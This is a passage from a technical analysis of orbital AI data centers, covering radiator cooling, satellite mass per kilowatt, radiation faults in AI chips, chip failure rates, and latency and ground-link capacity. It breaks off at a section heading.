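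Another error offsets this one. Forethought assumes that the Sun shines directly on one face of the radiator, which adds 123 W/m² of heat. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun stays off to one side, so a designer can mount the radiator at a right angle to the solar array, with its edge toward the Sun. The radiator then absorbs almost no direct sunlight for most of the year. With both faces exposed to Earth, it removes 645 W/m² at 20°C and 878 W/m² at 40°C, within 2% of Forethought's figures. Forethought's areas are therefore about right for an edge-on radiator, but up to a fifth too small for one that faces the Sun.

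### Why not run the radiator hotter

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 80°C, Forethought's panel would remove 1,485 W/m², and 100 kW would need only 67 m². The chips limit how hot the coolant can be. They slow down automatically at about 83 to 85°C and run 15 to 25 degrees hotter than the liquid that cools them, so Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but it would need power and moving parts, and Forethought concluded that it was probably not worth it.

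Hot chips also waste power, because more current leaks through their transistors. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from the published specifications of Nvidia's Rubin chip and estimated that raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C would increase the energy needed per token, the small unit of text that a language model produces, by 29%. By Forethought's formula, each square meter of radiator would remove 23% more heat at the higher temperature. Producing the same amount of text would therefore require a slightly larger radiator and a 29% larger solar array. This extrapolation suggests that a coolant temperature of about 40 to 45°C is near the best choice for such chips.

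### The dispute over cooling

Many engineers think cooling will make orbital data centers unworkable, and they can point to the largest radiators now in space, those on the International Space Station. The station's main cooling system sheds roughly 70 kW through 422 m² of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to an analysis that Tom's Hardware cites. Forethought puts the radiators' performance at about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for a 100 kW satellite would weigh 7.7 tonnes, or 77 kg/kW, almost eight times Musk's goal for the entire satellite. *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, an assessment by the consultancy Forrester, argues that heat could limit orbital data centers more than launch capacity does.

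Reliability is also a concern. A liquid radiator's pumps can fail, a grain of debris can puncture its thin pipes, and no one will be there to repair them. Google's researchers, who want the idea to succeed, still list thermal management among the problems left for later work in space.

The comparison with the space station is weaker than it looks, mainly because the station's radiators run colder. They cool their ammonia to about −40°C, and a panel that cold emits little heat. From the figures above, they remove about 166 W/m², while Forethought's panel removes 633 W/m² at 20°C, or 3.8 times as much. The same figures imply that the station's radiators weigh about 13 kg/m². At 20°C, panels of that weight would come to 20 kg/kW instead of 77, which is still heavy but light enough for a satellite to carry.

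The rest of the improvement depends on lighter construction. Forethought's conservative design is a carbon-fiber panel 1.5 mm thick that weighs 2.4 kg/m², plus 50% for pipes, pumps and fluid. It would reject about 175 W of heat per kilogram at 20°C. A thinner honeycomb panel at 40°C would reject 360 W/kg. The closest hardware is a carbon-composite radiator that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground. Forethought estimates that a full system based on it would reject about 90 W/kg, which works out to 11 kg/kW. Nobody has flown a radiator with this kind of performance at the size an orbital data center needs. Turyshev allows for heavier panels, at 2 to 10 kg/m² including structure and puncture protection, and the upper end of that range is not far below the station's.

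Forrester's point about size applies only to some designs. A radiator's area is proportional to the heat it must shed, so ten 100 kW satellites need the same total area as one 1 MW satellite, and no single radiator has to be enormous. A large structure such as Starcloud-4 is harder to cool because it would have to pump heat from its computers across a radiator that might be hundreds of meters wide.

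Musk replies that "SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space," and points to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) roughly checks this claim for the Starlink V2 mini. At 370 K (97°C), the temperature at which Musk says AI chips are designed to run, the satellite would need 19 m² of two-sided radiator to shed 40 kW. In pictures, its radiators look two to three times smaller. Van Berkel suggests that the panels may produce less than 40 kW or that some of the power may go into batteries, and Google's lower estimate of 28 kW supports the first explanation. Van Berkel considers it plausible that passive cooling could extend to 100 kW. But the check ignores the heat a radiator absorbs and assumes the radiator is as hot as the chips, so it gives a minimum area. The Starlink fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can build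 reliable radiators for tens of kilowatts, but weaker evidence that it can cool a cabinet that puts out 120 kW in one small space.

AI1 has up to 110 m² of liquid radiators, with spare pumping loops and shielding against small meteoroids, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). If that area counts only one face of each panel and both faces emit heat, the radiators must average about 55°C to remove 120 kW, even when edge-on to the Sun. That is near the top of Forethought's range for coolant temperature. At the peak load of 150 kW, they would have to average about 72°C, which the satellite could probably sustain only for short periods. Jin lists average loads of 160 to 210 kW, which would require 78 to 100°C, so a satellite of that power must have larger radiators than the June design.

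Cooling therefore doesn't rule out orbital data centers, and the physics leaves a reasonable margin at 100 kW. However, it is still unclear how much a durable radiator will weigh, and the difference between 3 and 20 kg/kW is large enough to determine whether a design is competitive. Forethought's worst case, in which radiators make up 60% of the satellite's mass, adds between $1.7 billion and over $8 billion per gigawatt depending on the launch cost, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground. The first flight evidence should come from the AI1 prototypes, which Notebookcheck expects in early 2027.

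### Musk's 100 kW per tonne

The Starlink V3 array weighs 554 kg and produces 50.4 kW, or 91 W/kg. An array of that type with a starting output of 160 kW would weigh 1,756 kg, or 17.6 kg for each kilowatt that the satellite still supplies after five years. Forethought's lighter array produces 189 W/kg and weighs 8.4 kg/kW by the same measure. It produces more power per kilogram than any array in the survey of existing spacecraft that Turyshev uses, which ranges from 30 to 165 W/kg. Forethought's radiators add 5.7 kg/kW in the conservative design and 2.8 kg/kW in the light one.

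Arrays and radiators together therefore weigh between 11.2 and 23.3 kg/kW, excluding chips, structure, thrusters and laser terminals. Even the lightest combination exceeds the 10 kg/kW that Musk's goal of 100 kW per tonne allows for all components.

The 10 kg/kW goal looks closer if it refers to a new satellite. Without the extra panels that make up for wear, the arrays need only 5.6 to 11.6 kg/kW, and the lightest combination of arrays and radiators comes to 8.3 kg/kW. That leaves 1.7 kg/kW for the rest of the satellite. Nvidia's target for the Kyber Galaxy cabinet works out at about 4 kg/kW, so the computers alone would use more than twice the remaining allowance. A satellite that achieved 10 kg/kW when new would also be at 15 kg/kW after five years, because wear would cut its power by a third while its mass stayed the same.

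Leaving out the extra panels might still be sensible. Forethought expects about 9% of the chips to fail each year, so demand for power would fall nearly as fast as supply. Its model does not include this saving. Such a satellite would do less work each year, so its operator would have to compare its total output over five years, rather than its output on the first day, with that of a data center on the ground.

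SpaceX's published figures for AI1 are less ambitious than Musk's goal. SpaceX gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kW per ton, or about 14 kg/kW. AI1 would then weigh about 1.7 tonnes if the figure refers to its average load of 120 kW, or about 2.1 tonnes if it refers to its 150 kW peak. With Forethought's light components, 600 m² of array, 110 m² of radiator and a Kyber Galaxy would weigh about 1.4 tonnes, leaving 0.3 to 0.7 tonnes for the rest of the satellite. With the heavier components, they would weigh about 2.2 tonnes, more than the whole satellite. SpaceX's figure is therefore believable only if its arrays are much lighter than those on Starlink V3, and the larger arrays that Musk announced in October will make it harder to achieve.

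Turyshev's mass estimate is much higher than Forethought's. Turyshev estimates that a 1 MW system in an orbit with plenty of sunlight needs 5,640 m² of solar panels and 2,500 m² of radiating surface. If both faces of each radiator panel emit, that is 125 m² of panel per 100 kW, close to Forethought's area. The arrays, batteries and radiators come to 29.4 kg/kW, and the rest of the spacecraft raises the total to 34–59 kg/kW. The two studies roughly agree on area but differ on mass per square meter. Turyshev relies more on what the space industry has already built, and Forethought on what mass production might achieve.

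In a later study, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) designs a repairable cluster of ten 100 kW satellites with one in reserve, about 200 replaceable cartridges of computers, and robots that swap them. Providing the kind of maintenance that data centers get on Earth raises the mass to between 50 and 75 kg/kW. That figure would be of little use to SpaceX and Starcloud if they replace whole satellites instead of repairing them.

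### Designs that combine the parts

A conventional satellite has separate structures for its solar cells, computers and radiator, connected by heavy cables and pipes. Gaalema and colleagues propose a panel that combines all three. Each panel is about 1.7 m square, and thin solar cells on its front feed 1 kW to a chip at its center. A vacuum gap keeps most of the cells' heat from reaching the vapor chamber behind them, a flat sealed container in which water evaporates next to the chip and condenses over the rest of the surface. The chamber spreads the chip's heat without a pump, and its back face radiates the heat into space.

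Because the radiator also supports the solar cells, the whole panel weighs 3.15 kg/m², and the cells and their wiring account for 0.52 kg/m² of that. About 16,000 panels would unroll from a single Starship into a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long, stiffened by inflated tubes. The satellite would weigh 150 tonnes and supply 16 MW. The predicted 112.5 kW per tonne, or 8.9 kg/kW, would beat Musk's goal. The chips would run at about 40°C, which should make them more efficient and reliable.

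The proposal assumes that every component will be custom-developed. Its solar cells combine silicon with perovskite, a newer material, and reach 27% efficiency at 70°C. Its computers weigh about 0.6 kg/kW, less than a sixth of Nvidia's target for Kyber Galaxy. The figure of 112.5 kW per tonne is for new cells, and wear of 8% a year would reduce it to 74 kW per tonne after five years. The design shows that 10 kg/kW is physically possible, but gives little indication of when a company could buy such panels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect satellites to eventually combine power, computing and cooling. They compare this to phone makers merging separate chips into one, and leave it for a stage after Suncatcher's present design.

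Bargatin and colleagues cut the mass differently, by hanging thousands of small computers, each with its own solar panels and radiator, on a vertical chain of tethers from a few kilometers to a few tens of kilometers long. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, and the upper end tends to fly outward, so the chain stays taut and upright without a rigid frame. Pressure from sunlight on the slightly angled panels keeps them facing the Sun. In simulations of a meteoroid strike, the twisting spread along the chain within an hour or two and stayed below half a degree. Three parallel tethers protect against a break. The longest versions would supply about 20 MW.

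Each unit on the chain weighs 10 kg and supplies 2 kW, which is only 5 kg/kW. Its two discs of thin plastic film carry cadmium-telluride solar cells of about 10% efficiency and weigh about 2 kg with their frames. The radiator weighs 5 kg. That leaves 3 kg for the processors, the rest of the cooling loop and a 2 cm thick shield of water and aluminum. This allowance looks too small, because such a shield around a box 20 cm on each side would weigh more than 5 kg even if it were all water. The authors call the thermal design preliminary. Tethers up to 31.7 km long have flown in orbit, but none had thousands of computers attached.

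### The three mass cases

A satellite's total mass will depend on which of these components its builder can get. The table shows the hardware a satellite would need in three cases that cover most of the plausible range, with masses in kilograms per kilowatt supplied to computing.

| | 10 kg/kW | 20 kg/kW | 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Integrated panels, new cells | Light separate parts | Starlink-type arrays and an ordinary cabinet |
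| Solar arrays | 1.4 | 8.4 | 17.6 |
| Radiators | 6.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Computers | 0.6 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| Left for everything else | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| A 100 kW satellite | 1 tonne | 2 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| A gigawatt | 10,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |

The 10 kg/kW case needs parts that nobody has built, and it makes no allowance for wear, so Musk's goal is best treated as a limit that later generations of hardware might approach.

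The 20 kg/kW case matches the Starlink V2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and has panels that produce about 28 kW by Google's estimate. The match is partly a coincidence, because that satellite carries antennas instead of computers and its power rating is for new panels in full sunlight. But the separate parts in the table add up to the same total, including five years of wear and about 5 kg/kW left for structure, thrusters and links. SpaceX's 14 kg/kW for AI1 falls between this case and Musk's goal. For a first generation that SpaceX builds in large numbers, 20 kg/kW seems the most reasonable single estimate.

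The 40 kg/kW case follows from Forethought's cautious launch figures. In its slow scenario, 1,095 Starship flights carry about 4 GW, which at 150 tonnes per flight is 41 kg/kW. Forethought's statement that radiators would be 8 to 13% of the satellite's mass implies a similar total of 35 to 44 kg/kW. Starlink V3 also comes to 40 kg/kW, based on the 2,000 kg mass that van Berkel lists and 50.4 kW of solar power. A company that adapted existing satellites without much effort to save weight would probably end up near this figure. It is not a worst case, since most of Turyshev's range lies above it. Radiators as heavy as the space station's would push even a satellite with light arrays and computers close to 40 kg/kW.

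## Keeping chips working under radiation and without repair

Van Berkel gives the design life of satellites in low Earth orbit as about five years, and Forethought assumes the same for orbital data centers. During that time, radiation will cause chip faults that are rare on the ground, and no technician will be there to replace failed parts.

### Slow damage and sudden faults

Much of the radiation in low Earth orbit comes from protons that Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner Van Allen belt. The belt is most intense 3,000 to 4,000 km up, and satellites at 500 to 1,000 km fly through its lower edge. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system add a steady background, and the Sun adds occasional bursts.

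Total ionizing dose is damage that builds up slowly as passing particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers. As the charge accumulates, transistors leak more current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually fail. Engineers measure the dose in rad, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material. Modern chips tolerate this damage fairly well because their thinner insulating layers trap less charge.

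A single-event effect is an instant fault caused by one particle. The particle may flip a bit in memory, crash the processor or trigger latchup, a short circuit inside the chip that can burn it out unless the satellite cuts the power quickly. It may also disturb a calculation without setting off an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, a particular weakness of AI chips is that a single fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler that hands out work, can spread to many of the chip's calculating units. As transistors shrink, one particle also becomes more likely to flip several bits at once.

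### Hardened chips or shielded ordinary ones

Spacecraft builders have long relied on radiation-hardened chips, which have circuits or materials altered to reduce damage from particles. Starlink satellites carry hardened versions of two commercial chips. But hardened chips are expensive and slow, and van Berkel notes that they are several generations behind ordinary ones. They also trail in memory bandwidth and AI software, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026).

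The lag matters more in orbit than on the ground. Forethought estimates that new chips deliver 5 to 10 times as much computing per watt every few years. A hardened chip that far behind would need 5 to 10 times the solar panels and radiators to do the same work. Starcloud, Google and SpaceX have therefore all chosen ordinary AI chips.

Ordinary chips need a shield, usually made of aluminum. If Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's computer for SpaceX's satellites, fits in a box 80 cm on each side, walls 10 mm thick would weigh about 100 kg. That adds nearly 0.9 kg/kW to a satellite that supplies 120 kW. A 20 kg/kW satellite can easily carry that, but a 10 kg/kW satellite has only about 1.5 kg/kW to spare. Cost is a smaller concern. Forethought estimates that, at $500 per kilogram, launching a 20 mm shell to protect roughly $9 million of chips would cost about $200,000.

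Shielding works much better against slow damage than against sudden faults. Behind 10 mm of aluminum, most of the remaining particles are energetic protons and cosmic rays, and a thicker wall stops few of them. A 67 million electronvolt (MeV) proton, for example, can pass through about 18 mm of aluminum. The computers have to handle the resulting errors in other ways.

### Google's test of its Trillium chip

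The best public evidence on how radiation affects an AI chip comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who tested Google's Trillium TPU with a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They ran the chip at full power in an ordinary server while 67 MeV protons struck it. The main heatsink would have blocked the beam, so they aimed it from below, through the server's case, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. These layers slowed the protons by varying amounts. The 8 cm wide beam covered both the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside it.

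In Google's planned orbit, a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. The test beam could deliver 2 to 1,000 rad a minute, so at its highest setting it could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds. While exposed to the beam, the chip ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a complete transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots.

The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, 2.7 times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested and 20 times the five-year dose. The team saw no permanent failure that it could attribute to accumulated damage.

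Sudden faults were much more common. The table converts Google's measurements into rates at 150 rad a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 a year | 10 an hour |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 a year | 3.9 an hour |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | One in 33 years | One every 29 hours |

The server's own processor also crashed about once per 450 rad, and its memory about once per 400 rad. Combined, these rates amount to about 0.7 crashes per server each year.

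The test makes it unlikely that accumulated dose will end the life of a well-shielded Trillium within five years. Forethought cites similar results from NASA, which exposed Nvidia chips to 6,000 rad without a permanent failure. But Google exposed only one chip to 15,000 rad, and a short exposure can't reproduce years of heat and wear. The test beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which are more likely to cause destructive latchup. The results may also not apply to later chips. Sensitivity to single particles used to fall with each generation, but Google's researchers note that this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometer generation.

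### One chip answering requests

A Trillium chip doing inference in this orbit would make a silent error about once every six weeks. At one request per second, that is one error in 3.6 million requests. Google's figure of about one in 3 million matches the most error-prone workload it tested, which failed once per 14.4 rad.

Occasional radiation errors are probably acceptable for a chatbot. An error in a calculation spoils only the answers in progress, and many errors make no visible difference. A flipped bit in the stored model is worse because it can affect every later answer. But the model's parameters don't change during inference, so the operator can reload a clean copy from time to time.

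Long tasks face more risk than the figure per request suggests. A cabinet of 72 chips with Trillium's error rate would have a silent corruption about every 14 hours, so the chance of at least one while an AI agent ran on it for eight hours would be about 44%. The error might affect another user's work or do no harm, but a customer using the agent for accounting or engineering would want some way to check the results.

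### Ten thousand chips training together

Training is more vulnerable because the chips keep combining their results, so a wrong number from one chip can enter the average that all the others use, and then the model. At Google's measured rate, 10,000 chips would produce about ten silent corruptions an hour. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Google's rate per chip is several thousand times as high, although Meta could count only the corruption it noticed.

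Forethought doesn't expect errors to be a serious problem for training, since later steps may correct them and no single chip holds the whole state of the run. Google's researchers say the effect on training needs further study. Their caution seems better founded, because Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, while Google's measurements imply 3.4, at least 34 times as many. Forethought also quotes Google's result as one such error per 10 million inferences, or about three a year at one inference per second, which conflicts with its own estimate. Different memory designs may explain part of the gap.

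Uncorrectable memory errors at least announce themselves, but each one can halt the run. The usual remedy is checkpointing, which means saving the state of the run regularly and returning to the last saved copy after a fault. Turyshev approximates the share of computing time lost as

t/τ + R(r + τ/2),

where t is the time needed to save a checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints, R the rate of faults and r the time needed to recover. The loss is smallest when τ is about √(2t/R).

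Memory errors and crashes would stop a training run on 10,000 Trillium chips, eight to a server, about four times an hour. If saving the run's state took 10 seconds and recovery took one minute, the best interval between saves would be a little over two minutes, and the run would lose about 22% of its time. With a five-minute recovery, the formula gives a loss of nearly half, although it is accurate only for small losses. On the ground, Meta's larger run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Large training runs in orbit would therefore need better memory protection or very fast recovery, even if the links between satellites could carry the data.

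### Defenses and what they cost

The standard protection for memory is an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. Forethought expects a chip like the H100 to have hundreds of flipped bits a day in its high-bandwidth memory. A common code corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two, and needs 12.5% more storage. Codes that can survive the loss of a whole memory device need tens of percent more. The hardware can also read through the memory regularly and repair single flips before a second one occurs in the same block.

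These codes do little against errors in calculations, and in Google's test the processor's logic and on-chip memory caused most of the silent corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a commercial AI chip for more than three million simulator hours. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and other faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid value. Software can catch infinities and invalid values with little computation, but a wrong number of a plausible size is much harder to spot.

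The most direct way to check for errors is to run a calculation twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Running it three times and taking the majority answer triples the computation but also corrects the error. That much extra computation is reasonable for steering a satellite but far too much for most AI work.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in an AI model, can be checked with less computation. After a chip multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, to get C, software can pick a random vector x and compare Cx with A(Bx). The check takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the original calculation. For n = 4,096, that is less than 0.1% extra arithmetic. The total overhead is higher because the chip has to fetch the matrices again. Rounding also hides small errors, but checks of this kind could still catch many of the large errors that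 do the most harm. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends layering several defenses, with codes for memory, checkpoints for long jobs, duplication for critical steps and sanity checks on the output.

### Higher orbits receive far more radiation

SpaceX's license allows orbits from 500 to 1,002 km, and the radiation dose differs greatly across that range. By Forethought's rule of thumb, the number of trapped protons rises about tenfold for every 300 km of altitude. The table is based on 10 mm of aluminum shielding and the assumption that silent data corruption rises in proportion to the dose.

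| Altitude | Dose per year | Silent corruptions per chip per year | Time to reach 2,000 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 rad | 3 | 40 years |
| 550 km | 150 rad | 9 | 13 years |
| 800 km | 1,000–2,000 rad | 59–118 | 1–2 years |
| 1,000 km | About 2,000–4,000 rad | 118–235 | 6–12 months |

The first three doses come from Forethought. The range for 1,000 km is a rough estimate. Extending Forethought's rule to that altitude gives about 4,700 rad a year if Google's 150 rad applies at 550 km, as Forethought assumes, or 2,200 rad if it applies at 650 km, the altitude of Google's example cluster. Turyshev's figures suggest that 4,700 rad is too high. They give 2,400 to 4,000 rad a year at 1,200 km behind only a few millimeters of aluminum, and the dose should be lower at 1,000 km behind a thicker wall.

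At 1,000 km, memory like Trillium's would take about a year or less to reach the dose at which Google saw irregularities. That dose wouldn't necessarily destroy the memory, since the chip kept working at much higher doses, but there would be no safety margin for a five-year life. SpaceX could use thicker shields there, accept a shorter life or put its AI satellites in the lower part of its altitude range.

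Thin shielding is a problem even in low orbits. Turyshev estimates that chips behind 3.5 mm of aluminum at 600 km would receive about 5,000 rad over five years, reaching 2,000 rad after two. Thinning the shielding to save mass could therefore remove much of the margin found in Google's test.

### Solar storms

A solar storm can affect thousands of satellites at once. X-rays arrive about eight minutes after an eruption and can disrupt sensors. Energetic protons follow within about an hour, causing a burst of errors and adding to the accumulated radiation dose. A cloud of charged gas may arrive 18 hours to several days later and heat the upper atmosphere, which then expands and slows satellites.

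The protons reach low altitudes most easily near the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near both poles on every circuit, so it can't avoid these regions. An operator can pause the computers and cut their power, which prevents wrong results and latchup but not accumulated damage to the chips and solar cells. Even three days of pauses a year would reduce the year's computing by less than 1%.

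The drag from a moderate storm in February 2022 brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were still at an altitude of only 210 km. Satellites at their working altitude of about 550 km used their thrusters to stay up. Forethought counts only a handful of satellites damaged by or lost to space weather in the past 40 years, most of them in much higher orbits.

An extreme solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 would be a much harder test. Forethought estimates that such storms recur every 150 to 500 years, which implies a 1 to 3% chance of one during a satellite's five-year life. It suggests that satellites could power down and turn edge-on to reduce drag, but is uncertain how much damage they would likely suffer. Spare satellites in similar orbits would face the same storm, so an operator would also need replacements on the ground.

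### Where the 9% failure rate comes from

Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, such as manufacturing defects, heat and worn connections. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9% of its computing each year, based on Meta's Llama 3 training run. It describes the 419 unexpected interruptions in that run as hardware failures, but Meta's list also includes 54 software bugs. All 419 would correspond to an annual rate of 17% per chip. The 9% matches two entries in the list, 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory:

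(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%.

Meta's count of interruptions includes faults from which chips can recover. A chip with a memory error can often be used again after a restart that retires the damaged part of its memory. If all 72 memory faults were temporary and all 148 faulty chips were permanent losses, the annual rate of permanent loss would be about 6%. Some of the faulty chips may also have recovered. Meta's chips were fairly new, and electronics tend to fail more often early in life. A satellite builder can run chips on the ground for a few weeks and discard those that fail.

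Other differences make failures more likely or more harmful in orbit. The 9% excludes damage from radiation and the shaking of launch. It also excludes failed network equipment, which Meta's technicians could replace. On a satellite, such a failure could cut off many healthy chips. A failed coolant pump is particularly dangerous. In Turyshev's example, a 5 kW computer module that loses its coolant heats up by about 0.4°C a second and uses up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute. The satellite must cut the power itself within seconds, before an operator on the ground can react.

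For planning purposes, Turyshev assumes that 12% of these modules fail each year and sets a target of losing no more than 1 to 3% of whole satellites. A 5 kW module would hold about three chips of the kind planned for AI1, so this assumed, unmeasured module failure rate is equivalent to roughly 4% per chip, less than half of Forethought's rate.

Flights so far, including those of the Chinese satellites that have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model, can't establish how often chips fail in orbit. A single chip like the one on Starcloud-1 would have a 91% chance of surviving its first year even at a 9% annual failure rate, so its survival would be weak evidence of a lower rate. Measuring the rate to within about a fifth would take around 25 failures, or 280 chip-years at 9% a year. Four AI1 satellites with 72 chips each could provide that in a year, so a small pilot fleet would be enough to measure the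 failure rate, which is the weakest number in this calculation.

### The average loss is about 20%, not 38%

At 9% a year, 0.91⁵ = 62% of the chips still work after five years. Forethought uses the missing 38% as the penalty for having no repairs. However, that is the loss on the last day. On the first day, nothing has failed. If s is the share still working at the end, the average share over the whole period is

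(1 − s) ÷ (−ln s),

which comes to 80%. The satellites therefore lose about 20% of their potential computing.

| Annual loss | Still working after five years | Average loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 73% | 14% |
| 9% | 62% | 20% |
| 14% | 47% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 40% |

An operator needs about 25% more satellites to make up for a 20% average loss. An operator that promised full capacity until the last day would need 60% more at the start, but a company that launches new satellites every year has little reason to make that promise. The 14% row roughly combines Turyshev's module failures with the middle of the target for satellite losses.

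The surviving chips also have to be able to work together. A cabinet of 72 chips that loses 9% of them a year would have about 45 left after five years. If every chip can reach every other through working switches, software can regroup the survivors into five sets of eight. If the wiring fixes the chips in sets of eight and a job needs a complete set, only about 2% of the sets would still be usable. Google's researchers call spare capacity the simplest answer to failures, but it helps only if the network can route around the failed chips.

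### Why it may make sense to accept the losses

AI chips lose value quickly even when they keep working, because newer ones do more with the same power, so a chip that fails late has less value left to lose. In one of Turyshev's examples, a working chip loses 20% of its value a year relative to new ones, and 10% of chips fail each year. Failures then reduce the satellite's lifetime value by 18%, compared with 21% if the chips kept their full value. The reduction would be smaller still if new chips improved faster.

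Aging is still a disadvantage for orbit overall. On the ground, an operator can replace old chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, but a satellite's solar panels and radiators burn up with its chips when it reenters the atmosphere.

Repair in orbit would avoid some of that waste, but it needs many deliveries. Turyshev's robot-serviced design would take 5,300 to 9,000 tonnes of parts and supplies a year for each gigawatt. It would replace twice as many computer modules for being out of date as for failing. Replacing whole satellites every five years would take about 4,000 tonnes a year per gigawatt in the 20 kg/kW case, or 5,000 with enough extra satellites to cover a 20% average loss. With the same allowance for losses, the 40 kg/kW case would take about 10,000 tonnes, and repair might become worthwhile. For light satellites, replacement is probably better than repair, provided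 that chips fail no faster in orbit than Meta's did on the ground.

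## Links, latency and which AI workloads fit

Chips in orbit have to exchange data with people on the ground and, for some jobs, with chips on other satellites. The delay in sending data to and from the ground is a minor problem for most uses of AI. The speed of the links between satellites largely determines which work could move to orbit.

### How long a user would wait

A signal takes about 2 ms to reach a satellite 650 km overhead. But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit pass overhead only near local sunrise and sunset. At noon or midnight on the equator, the orbit is a quarter of the way round the Earth, and a signal relayed between satellites over that distance takes about 37 ms each way. The distance is shorter at high latitudes because the orbit passes near the poles. London, for example, is never more than about 5,200 km from the plane of the orbit, roughly half the maximum at the equator.

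Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) modeled the signal's full round trip in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*. A user directly below the orbit who connects through a network like Starlink would wait 5.4 ms, and a user 10,000 km away would wait about 80 ms. Sending the request from that same distance by fiber to a ground station under the orbit would take about 150 ms, because light is slower in glass and cables rarely run straight. These figures cover travel time only, so queues and detours would add to them.

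A language model takes much longer than 80 ms to answer a prompt. The benchmark figures that Troch and colleagues use imply that Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, needs roughly 0.6 seconds to start answering a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a little over 3 seconds for one of 32,000. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token answer then takes another five seconds. For the shorter prompt, an extra 80 ms of latency lengthens the whole exchange by less than 2% and doesn't slow the text once it starts.

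AI agents are more sensitive to latency because they often call tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. If the tools stay on the ground, each call that depends on the last one needs another round trip. Two hundred such calls at 80 ms each would add 16 seconds, which matters little in an hour-long task but would be annoying in a one-minute one. The operator could avoid some of this delay by running common tools on the satellite. An 80 ms round trip is too long for a robot that needs a new command every 50 ms.

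The satellites' own motion causes another delay. During a conversation, a model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. About 49 minutes later, the satellite holding that cache is on the far side of the Earth, and a signal takes up to 74 ms each way to reach it. The operator can accept the delay, send the cache to a satellite closer to the user, or have another satellite recompute it.

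### Getting data to and from the ground

Data volume is a separate problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers*, call ground links a critical bottleneck because data centers exchange petabits per second internally, while links to space carry gigabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The comparison is misleading for inference, since most of that internal traffic never has to leave the satellite.

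Text needs very little link capacity. Suppose a satellite with one cabinet of chips produced a million tokens a second, a generous figure, at about four bytes each. Its output would be 32 megabits per second, which an ordinary radio link can carry. The 8,300 satellites in a gigawatt fleet would together send down about 270 gigabits per second (Gbps). If users sent up ten times as much text as they received, the total would be around 3 terabits per second (Tbps). Video would need far more capacity, over 40 Tbps for the fleet if each satellite streamed to 1,000 viewers at 5 megabits per second.

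Lasers offer more capacity than radio, but clouds block them and turbulent air distorts them. The fastest demonstration that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite is NASA's TBIRD mission, which reached 200 Gbps between low Earth orbit and the ground in 2023. About 15 such links running continuously could carry all the text traffic of the gigawatt fleet. An operator needs ground stations in several climates to maintain service in bad weather. If each of four distant stations had clear skies 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be cloudy less than 1% of the time.

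A satellite also passes over any one ground station within minutes, so it needs many stations or a relay. SpaceX plans to send its AI satellites' traffic by laser into the Starlink network, which already has ground stations. Google's researchers think radio is enough for a pilot, but Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* lists fast ground communication among the significant remaining engineering problems.

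Loading a model is manageable too. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a terabyte, which takes 40 seconds to send at 200 Gbps, and satellites can then pass copies to one another. Training text of 15 trillion tokens, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3, takes up about 60 terabytes and can be sent in 40 minutes at the same speed. Ground links therefore limit work with video and other bulky data, but they are not the reason training is hard in orbit.

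### Why faster links need shorter distances

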